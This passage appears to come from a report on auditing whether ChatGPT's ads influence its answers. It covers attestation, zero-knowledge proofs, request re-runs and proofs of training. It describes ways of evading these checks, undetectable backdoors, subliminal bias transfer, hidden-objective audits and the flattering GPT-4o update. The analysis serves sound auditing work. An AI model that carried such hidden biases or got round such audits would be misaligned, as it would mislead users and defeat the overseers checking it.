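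Comparing the log's signed summaries exposes such a split view only if enough people take part. If 1,000 users receive a false list, and one app in 10,000 sends the list's signed summary to an outside group for comparison, the chance that anybody catches the difference is under 10%. A stronger arrangement uses witnesses, independent organisations that each sign one summary of the log at a time, after checking that it extends the previous one. The app accepts a summary only if, say, three out of four witnesses have signed it. OpenAI would then need at least two witnesses to sign conflicting summaries to maintain two lists.

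When the list contains many approved versions, the witnesses can't stop OpenAI from choosing which users get which version. OpenAI could run twenty at once for experiments and give version 7 to people who shop a lot. If version 7's prompt made the chatbot recommend products more readily, the log would show that the version existed but not who received it. To reduce this risk, the user's app could choose at random from the currently approved versions, or OpenAI could limit itself to two or three.

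Making users anonymous would also help, since a provider can't single out people it can't identify. Apple's Private Cloud Compute hides the device's internet address by passing requests through a relay run by another company. ChatGPT would benefit less because its users log in and it stores notes about them. Its operator would have to choose which server handles a request without using the account or the notes.

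### Unmeasured settings and closed files

The standard fix for unmeasured settings, such as the configuration files Trail of Bits found in Meta's service, is to hash each file before using it.

It is hard to find every input missing from the published list. Reviewers can start the approved software on a machine with no network or disk, give it only the listed inputs, and see whether it still works. If it stops because it can't reach a settings server, that server is an unlisted input. The test misses software that starts with default values but would use a settings server if one were available, so reviewers also have to read the code that opens files and connections. The host can also affect a few things that don't look like files, including the clock, the number of processors and the start-up options. The program should fix these values or include them in the measurement.

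Closed software presents a different problem, because an attestation report can identify a file that no outsider has read. The noninterference argument still applies, since it works even for code that nobody can interpret. A closed component can therefore run inside an open one that controls everything it receives. Some of NVIDIA's libraries for neural-network arithmetic are closed-source and could run this way. Reviewers can also confirm that OpenAI uses the same files NVIDIA gives everyone else.

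Isolating a closed component from the ads system does not keep ad data out of the answers if the data is already in the component. OpenAI could compile a list of this month's sponsors into it and release a new version each month. A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could look for such a list, and a rule that closed files may change only once a year would make the list less useful. Neither measure helps with the model's weights, because they are an enormous closed file and nobody knows how to search them for a preference.

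### Old builds and old firmware

An operator might go back to an old build during an outage, or because it earned more, so the design makes approvals expire. The user's app has to check the expiry date itself, because the server gets its time from the operator's machine.

Firmware needs the same protection, so each AMD processor derives its signing key partly from its firmware version. A chip running old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as if it were up to date. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this protection on EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. Using software alone, they extracted the secret from which the chip derives all its keys, which allows an attacker to forge a report for any firmware version. An update can't make an extracted secret safe again, so a cautious verifier would have to reject the whole generation of processors.

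Version numbers can also mislead in more ordinary ways. When AMD patched the August 2026 flaw on the same processor family, it left the bootloader's version number unchanged and listed a separate bit in the platform information. A verifier that checked only the version number apparently could not determine whether the machine had the fix.

The operator can also replace stored data with an older copy. A user might delete the note "prefers cushioned shoes" from ChatGPT's memory, and the operator might then restore yesterday's copy, whose signature is still valid. The app can prevent this by remembering a hash of the latest notes and refusing anything older. If someone uses ChatGPT on several devices, the devices would need to agree on which copy is the latest, so a new phone would have to get the hash from an old one.

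### Covert channels

A covert channel carries information by a means not intended for communication, such as the time a message takes to arrive. If the ads system encoded information in message delays, the delays would have no effect on an answering service whose reviewed code doesn't act on them.

The operator can also take the subtler approach of watching and interfering. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to research that traced in fine detail, from the host, how protected Intel machines use their memory. AMD regards such side channels as outside its own threat model and advises developers to write code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secret data. This is standard practice for encryption but hard for a search engine, whose work depends on what it finds.

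The host could recognise from these patterns that the retrieval service is about to send a page about Birch, the shoe brand that buys no ads. It could then hold the message back until the search times out, so that Arrow comes first in the answer even though every signature is valid. This would take considerable skill, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it.

The program can make interference with its sources nearly useless by fetching them as a single encrypted package of fixed size. If the package doesn't arrive, the program returns an error instead of answering from whatever it has. The host might also cut off an answer whose length suggested that it favoured Birch over the advertiser, Arrow, hoping that the user would try again and get a different one. The second attempt gives the same answer if the app resends the request with the same random seed and package of sources, and the software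 also removes the effects of batching. The operator can still make some answers fail, and only a record of failures by topic would reveal that questions about shoes fail more often when Arrow is running a campaign.

### Proving the computation without trusting a chip

Cryptography offers a way to check an answer without relying on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a chatbot, the provider would publish a hash of the weights, h_w, and a hash of the context, h_c. It would then prove that some w and c exist for which

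H(w) = h_w, H(c) = h_c and F(w, c, r) = y,

where r and F are the random seed and the network with its sampling software, as before, and y is the answer the user received. A false proof is practically impossible to construct, even for someone who owns the machine. Fitting a device to the memory would achieve nothing.

The obstacle is the amount of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a complete run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. One run over a finished text can cover every word in it, so proving a whole answer takes roughly this long. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours. A prover 100 times faster would still take nearly 12 minutes for an answer that the model wrote in seconds. Other groups have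 since worked on faster provers, but none appears to have published a proof for a model as large as those behind the leading chatbots.

The provider could prove a small sample instead. It would first publish the hashes for every answer, and an outsider would then choose at random which answers it had to prove. The order matters because a provider that knew the choice in advance could behave well on only those answers.

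Zero-knowledge proofs can also establish facts about a context that stays secret. OpenAI could prove that its hidden system prompt contains none of the names on a public list of advertisers, without showing anyone the prompt. That would be more informative than a bare hash, but a prompt that said "prefer the brands with the best-known slogans" would still pass.

### Running the request again

Checking a sample takes far less computation if the checker has the weights and repeats the work. The main difficulty is that an honest repetition on a different GPU can give slightly different numbers. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) addresses this. The provider records a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it runs, and the checker's software accepts small differences due to rounding but rejects larger ones. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical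 precision and raised no false alarms.

The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 300-token answer needs about 2.6 kilobytes. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the model can process the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

A modest sample would catch fairly rare cheating. If a provider altered one answer in 1,000, a checker who re-ran 3,000 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered answer. A checker who sampled one answer in 10,000 would reach 3,000 after the provider had produced 30 million answers, which ChatGPT probably does in well under a day.

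For advertising, the check has to cover how the words were chosen. A fingerprint of this kind shows that the stated model processed the text of an answer, but doesn't quite prove that the model wrote it. Software could insert "Arrow" wherever the model was undecided between two brands, then run the real model on the result. To rule this out, the checker needs the random seed and has to confirm that the model produces the same words with it.

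Re-running requests also requires someone to hold the model's weights and read users' conversations. OpenAI could set up a locked room where auditors re-run requests on machines they control, using only conversations from users who have agreed. Less demanding tests avoid both problems by comparing a service's answers statistically with those of a reference model. In the audit of unofficial services that Guan cites, 45.83% failed a check of whether they were running the model they claimed. The audit also found that a service could pass this check and still behave differently from the reference model, as one would expect if somebody had changed the prompt.

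Zero-knowledge proofs and re-runs both check whether a stated model produced this output from these inputs. They could replace the hardware report for this check, and they would catch an operator who secretly swapped the model or added a sentence to the context after publishing its hash. But neither checks how the inputs were chosen, so a ranker trained on ad clicks could leave out Birch's pages and both checks would still pass. Extending the proof to the ranker and its index would have the same limit as attesting them, because the proof would still start from files that somebody supplied.

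The weights enter the formula in the same way. A model that learned during training to prefer Arrow would give the same answer in the auditors' locked room as it gave to the user.

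## Influence that enters through training

A proof about ChatGPT's answering service takes the model's weights as given. If ad data influenced the model's training, its answers can favour advertisers even if the proof and the attestation are both valid.

Developers set the weights in stages, and ad data can get in at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to common questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developers then compare several candidate models and release one.

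### Routes into the weights

Advertising data influences training most directly when clicks or purchases are part of the score. Suppose a model writes two answers about training for a half marathon. The first explains how running shoes should fit, and human raters score it 0.80. The second leaves this out and scores 0.79. Readers of the second answer still need advice about shoes, so 3% of them click the shoe ad below it, compared with 1% for the first. If a developer adds the click rate to the score, the second answer gets 0.82 and the first gets 0.81, so the model learns to leave out the advice, even though no advertiser asked for this and neither answer mentions a brand.

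OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced cost-per-click bidding, in which an advertiser pays OpenAI when someone clicks its ad. It is sensible to use click rates to tune the ads system, but they also depend on what the chatbot's answer leaves out.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model's answers had become too flattering. The company later said it had added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward. Tests on a small group of users before the release had looked good. The episode shows that a plausible extra reward can change a model's behavior in ways that a large company's checks miss, although it did not involve ads.

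Ad data can also affect a model without entering any training file, if OpenAI uses it to choose between finished models. Suppose OpenAI trains 20 candidates that steer an average of 20% of conversations towards a purchase, with chance differences between them giving a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the candidate that steers most often also earns the most from ads, and OpenAI releases it, its rate will average about 21.9%. If each new round starts from the previous winner and varies by the same amount, the rate reaches almost 39% after ten rounds. In practice, the variation would probably shrink and users would complain, but this is still a realistic way for a model to develop a habit of creating openings for ads. Choosing among 20 candidates conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, which is too little to teach a model a list of sponsors but enough to strengthen one habit each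 round.

Promotional text is common in training data because the web is full of press releases, sponsored articles and reviews that earn a commission. Companies benefit from this whether or not they buy ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's own logs are a more specific risk, since they contain ads and conversations with sponsored agents. If OpenAI used stored conversations for fine-tuning, a shoe company's sales pitch could end up as an example of a good reply. The signatures in the attested design would also reduce this risk, because OpenAI could train only on replies that the answering service had signed.

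Content from business partners is harder to classify. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI pays some publishers to license their content. These payments give OpenAI no reason to favour the publishers' products. But a retailer that spends heavily on ads might also supply shoe-buying guides for fine-tuning. The model would then learn more about this retailer's shoes than about a competitor's and would probably recommend them more often. Auditors would have to ask whether OpenAI would have used the guides if the retailer had bought no ads.

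Finally, employees who see the ad results may adjust the model with those results in mind. Emails from the US antitrust case against Google show how pressure to do this can arise. In early 2019, Google's advertising managers were worried about slow growth in searches and wanted the search team's help. Ben Gomes, who ran search, wrote that his team was becoming too involved with ads. Google denies that its ads systems affect its ordinary search results, and the emails don't prove that they do.

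### What OpenAI has stated about training

OpenAI's public statements do not make clear whether advertising influences how its models are trained. The broadest statement refers to the model itself. OpenAI's ads chief, Asad Awan, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Awan could have meant the model's training or only its behaviour when it answers.

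OpenAI states on its help page for users that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses. Viewing, clicking, hiding or reporting an ad adds nothing to a user's ChatGPT memory. That rules out one route to the answering model's context, but training on clicks could still affect the weights that all users share.

In its February post, OpenAI promised to use early ad performance and feedback to improve relevance while keeping ads separate from answers. This seems to mean that the data trains the ads system, since the models that predict clicks and purchases must learn from such data. AdExchanger also reports that OpenAI trained the orchestrator, the language model that selects ads, to consider value to the user before value to the advertiser.

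None of these statements specifies whether OpenAI uses clicks, purchases or hidden ads to train the answering model, or whether the people who choose between model versions see revenue figures. The help page says that ChatGPT may refer in later chats to conversations in which a user asked about an ad, but not whether OpenAI trains on those conversations. OpenAI trains on conversations from free accounts unless the user opts out, so it would need a special rule to exclude conversations about ads. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI appear to have published nothing more specific about their own assistants.

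*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that without access to training data or fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether OpenAI has adjusted responses to favour a product.

### Preferences that nobody paid for

Models pick up preferences from ordinary text, so auditors who find that ChatGPT favours a brand have not shown that ads influenced it. In *The Invisible Hand* (2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues asked seven models to write code for 30 kinds of application. The models mostly chose services from Google and Amazon, and sometimes rewrote a user's existing code to replace another company's service. The most likely explanation is that the training data contained more code for the popular services.

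In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had models shop in a simulated online store and randomly varied prices, positions and labels to measure the effect of each. The models mostly bought a few products, which differed from model to model. A "Sponsored" label made a product less likely to sell. Updating a model could change which products sold best, so a brand's gain after OpenAI releases a new version may be due to chance.

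Neither experiment involved a model that had learned from ad data, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that did. An auditor could compare several hundred brands to see whether those that had increased their ad spending gained more from a model update than the rest. But a difference would not prove that ad data had influenced the model, because a company with a successful new shoe would probably buy more ads and also appear in more of the web pages used for training.

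### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows how an auditor could read every training file and still miss ad influence. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies that consisted of numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. Before fine-tuning, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. Afterwards it did so more than 60% of the time, although there was no mention of owls in the lists. Numbers from a model that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

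*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short geometric explanation. Suppose a biased "teacher" and a "student" begin with the same weights, θ. The teacher's weights are then θ + λΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change that created the bias and λ is its size. If training on the teacher's output changes the student's weights by δ, the square of the student's distance from the teacher changes by

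‖δ‖² − 2λ(δ · Δ).

When the student's change points even slightly in the teacher's direction, δ · Δ is positive. If the step is small enough, the second term outweighs the first, and the student moves closer to the teacher. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers can therefore also give the student some of the teacher's preference for owls. Consistent with this explanation, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally did not occur between models with different starting weights.

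The orchestrator in ChatGPT's ads system writes summaries of conversations. If OpenAI trained the answering model on those summaries, and both models began with the same weights, the orchestrator might pass on a commercial leaning even if no summary mentioned a product. OpenAI has not said whether the two models share an origin or whether it reuses the summaries. It could avoid the problem by not training the answering model on anything written or scored by a model that was trained on ad data.

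The effect may be too fragile to matter much in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on two small open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the rate at which a model named the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the prompt was the same as in training, but only to 12.9% when the prompt was empty. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

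Other methods of passing on a bias are more robust. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred biases between different families of models. Their datasets contained ordinary text, such as concise answers to questions, from which they had removed every explicit reference to the bias. The transfer survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing such defences by examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

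A dataset can still contain traces of a bias that no single example reveals. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted each answer into an embedding, subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then looked for the topics closest to the average. When they knew which model had written the data, the method detected 97% of the biases and raised a false alarm in 7% of the comparisons with other topics. When they didn't know, it detected 57% and raised a false alarm in 11%.

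OpenAI would know which of its models had written a dataset, so the better figures apply. But an auditor who checked one dataset for 1,000 brands at a 7% error rate would get about 70 false alarms. The method also tends to find a general category, such as religion, and cannot distinguish praise from criticism. It might show that a dataset was related to running shoes but not that it favoured Arrow, the invented brand from the worked design.

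Even the choice of examples can pass on a bias. Jürß and Liò describe work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who started with ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They kept only the pairs where a biased model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than an unbiased model did. Training on these pairs passed on the bias. A team that fine-tuned a model only on conversations that had led to a purchase would be selecting examples in a similar, though less precise, way.

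In all these experiments, the bias was strong and the whole dataset carried it. If only a thousandth of the training data were ad-influenced, the effect would probably be far smaller. The bias was also easy to find by testing the model instead of reading the data, because testers only had to ask the model for its favourite animal.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Testing the model can also fail if someone has deliberately planted the preference using a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that works with any model and uses a digital signature as the trigger. An added component checks whether part of the input is a valid signature and, if it is, changes the model's output. Only someone with the secret key can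 create a valid signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the change.

A reader of the modified model's code or weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, for certain simple networks that use randomly chosen features. The person training the network picks these features from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Even someone with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently distinguish this network from one trained honestly, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The proof doesn't extend to the transformers behind today's chatbots.

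This is weak evidence about ordinary advertising, because a preference that affects most people who ask about running shoes will show up in paired tests. A backdoor is useful to an advertiser only if its trigger appears in real conversations, but a merchant's web page could supply the trigger. Suppose OpenAI gave paying advertisers a signed string to put on their product pages, and the answering model praised any product whose page contained one. The noninterference test would keep the page fixed while the ad state changed, so both answers would contain the same praise. But this scheme would be fraud and would leave strange strings on public pages, so a badly chosen reward is a much more likely source of influence.

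Hidden preferences that don't use cryptography are easier to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result supports giving auditors the training data as well as access to the chatbot.

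### Comparing weights trained with and without ad data

The noninterference equation can cover training if the weights become an output instead of a fixed input. Let d be the ordinary training data, a the ad data, s the random seed, and T the whole training procedure, so that the weights are w = T(d, a, s). Training is independent of ads if

T(d, a, s) = T(d, a′, s)

for every pair a and a′, including the case where one is empty.

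As with answers, the simplest proof is to show that the training program cannot read any ad data. Runs with and without the ad data then have identical inputs and produce identical weights, as long as the software does its arithmetic in the same order each time. If the program does read ad data, somebody would have to train the model twice to measure the difference, which is far too expensive for a leading model. OpenAI could more easily repeat only the last stage, fine-tuning one copy of the same model with the ad data and another without it.

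Holding d fixed ignores the effect of ads on the ordinary training data, which includes users' conversations. Ads change what people ask. If an ad leads a user to ask about water filters and then give the answer a thumbs-up, that rating comes from an ordinary conversation, but the ad helped to cause it. OpenAI could reduce this effect by training only on conversations from accounts that have never received ads. A random 1% of free accounts that never get ads would be more representative than paying subscribers, who tend to have more money. With hundreds of millions of users, that 1% would still provide plenty of data.

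### Putting a number on the influence

A provider that wants to learn from some ad-influenced data could promise to limit the influence. Differential privacy, which researchers developed in 2006 to protect individuals in databases, provides a measurable limit. A training procedure satisfies it with bound b (usually written ε) if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in a single record and any set S of possible results,

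Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^b × Pr[T(D′) ∈ S].

The same limit applies to anything computed from the weights, including answers. If the two training sets differ in k records, the factor becomes e^(kb). Suppose a model would recommend Arrow's shoes in 10% of its answers if it had never seen Arrow's ad data:

| Bound per record | Records from Arrow | Factor | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 10.1% |
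| 0.01 | 50 | 1.65 | 16.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.72 | 27.2% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 148 | 99.4% |

With 50 records and a bound of 0.01, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the rate can't exceed 16.5%. With a bound of 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148, and 10% times 148 is far above 100%. The definition also applies to the answers that don't recommend Arrow, whose share can't fall below 90% divided by 148, or about 0.6%. The rate could therefore reach 99.4%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

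These are averages over all the random choices in training, but users get a single trained model. Suppose one training run in ten would produce a model that always recommended Arrow, and the other nine would produce models that never did. The average rate is 10%. A factor of 1.65 would let the chance of getting the model that favors Arrow rise to 16.5%, and its users would see Arrow every time.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any one record can move the weights and adding random noise to each update. The noise makes the model worse. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained this way from the start. Its bound was 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, apart from a tiny probability of failure. Google compared its quality to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. A bound of 2 gives a factor of 7.4, so a single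 sequence could raise a 10% rate to 74%. The bound of 0.01 in the table is 200 times smaller.

A large advertiser could also have 100,000 clicks instead of 50. OpenAI could deal with this by treating everything from one advertiser as a single record with a total bound of 0.5. Arrow could then raise its rate to at most 16.5%, however much it spent. But OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August, and most of them would benefit if ChatGPT encouraged people to buy things. Ten advertisers pushing in the same direction would bring the factor back to 148. Differential privacy can therefore protect one shoe brand from another, but it gives users little protection against a general push towards shopping. Leaving the ad data out of training gives a bound of zero without adding noise or reducing quality.

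### Proving what a model learned from

OpenAI would then have to prove that it had left the ad data out. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data", in which the developer gives a verifier the training examples in order, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The developer also has to set the random seed in a way that prevents it from trying many seeds and keeping a convenient one.

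The verifier can rerun a segment of the training, from one saved copy of the model to the next, and check that the result is close to the later copy. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns 30 of them, chosen at random. If the developer secretly added sponsored text in 100 segments, the verifier has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If all the text is in one segment, the chance is 3%. The verifier should therefore always rerun the final fine-tuning, where a few examples can have a large effect.

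Choi and colleagues also found a check that takes less computation. For a short time after training on an example, a model predicts that example slightly better than expected. The verifier can measure this effect in the saved copies to confirm that the model trained on the listed examples at the stated times. Their experiments used models with up to about a billion weights, and the checks caught every attack known from earlier work.

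This check is better at exposing false entries in the list than at finding text missing from it, because the verifier needs an example of the missing text to test for it. That is a serious weakness here, since OpenAI would have to prove that ad data is absent. A small amount of text can change a model. In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues used about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a lasting preference for a brand would probably need more text. Still, a few hundred documents are easy to hide among many millions.

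If the verifier could repeat training exactly, it would detect even a small addition, provided it happened to rerun the right segment. Ordinary reruns on different GPUs give slightly different weights, which leaves a little room for cheating. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, have the developer calculate with extra precision and record how it rounded certain numbers, so that the verifier can round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly on three types of GPU, and their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million weights.

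Zero-knowledge proofs would let OpenAI keep its data and weights secret. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues proved the training of an image model with 10 million weights. Proving each training step, which used 16 images, took about 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the largest language models are perhaps 100,000 times larger than this model.

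Attested training is the most practical option for a large model. The training program runs in a TEE, which signs a statement linking hashes of the program, the data, the settings and the finished weights. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this for small models. The extra computation is modest, but a large training run uses thousands of GPUs for months, and every GPU would need protection. Nobody appears to have published an attested training run for a model as large as those behind the leading chatbots. The physical attacks on TEEs also apply here, because the developer owns the machines.

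Even a perfect attestation of this kind identifies the files but not where they came from. If OpenAI chose the conversations in a file called "helpful conversations" by whether the user later bought something, the file's hash will still be correct. The lineage records that premise 4 of the attested design requires would have to show how those conversations were selected.

### The choice of objective

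Neither attested training nor a proof of training data covers the decision about what to train the model to do. Suppose OpenAI rewards answers that help people complete a task, and tells raters that a good answer suggests a practical next step. For someone planning a hike, the next step is often to buy equipment. The reward program uses no click or price data, the raters have never seen an ad, and auditors can confirm that the listed data produced the model's weights. OpenAI may still have kept that instruction because an earlier model trained with it brought in more ad revenue.

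This decision is a choice of T, which the equation holds fixed. One could extend the definition again to treat the decision as a function of what the decision-makers knew, but nobody could test it, because that would require rerunning a meeting with different revenue figures.

OpenAI could make its choice between models easier to audit. Before each comparison, it could publish a hash of a document listing the measures it would use and their weights, then show auditors the document afterwards. The people choosing between models would receive results on accuracy, usefulness and safety, while the ads team would keep the revenue figures to itself until the release. Auditors could check who had opened which figures, just as they check which programs can open a database.

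This would work best for small, frequent decisions, such as choosing among 20 candidates. It would work less well for the instruction about practical next steps, which might stay in use for years, long enough for the people responsible for it to learn from OpenAI's published accounts whether ad revenue had gone up.
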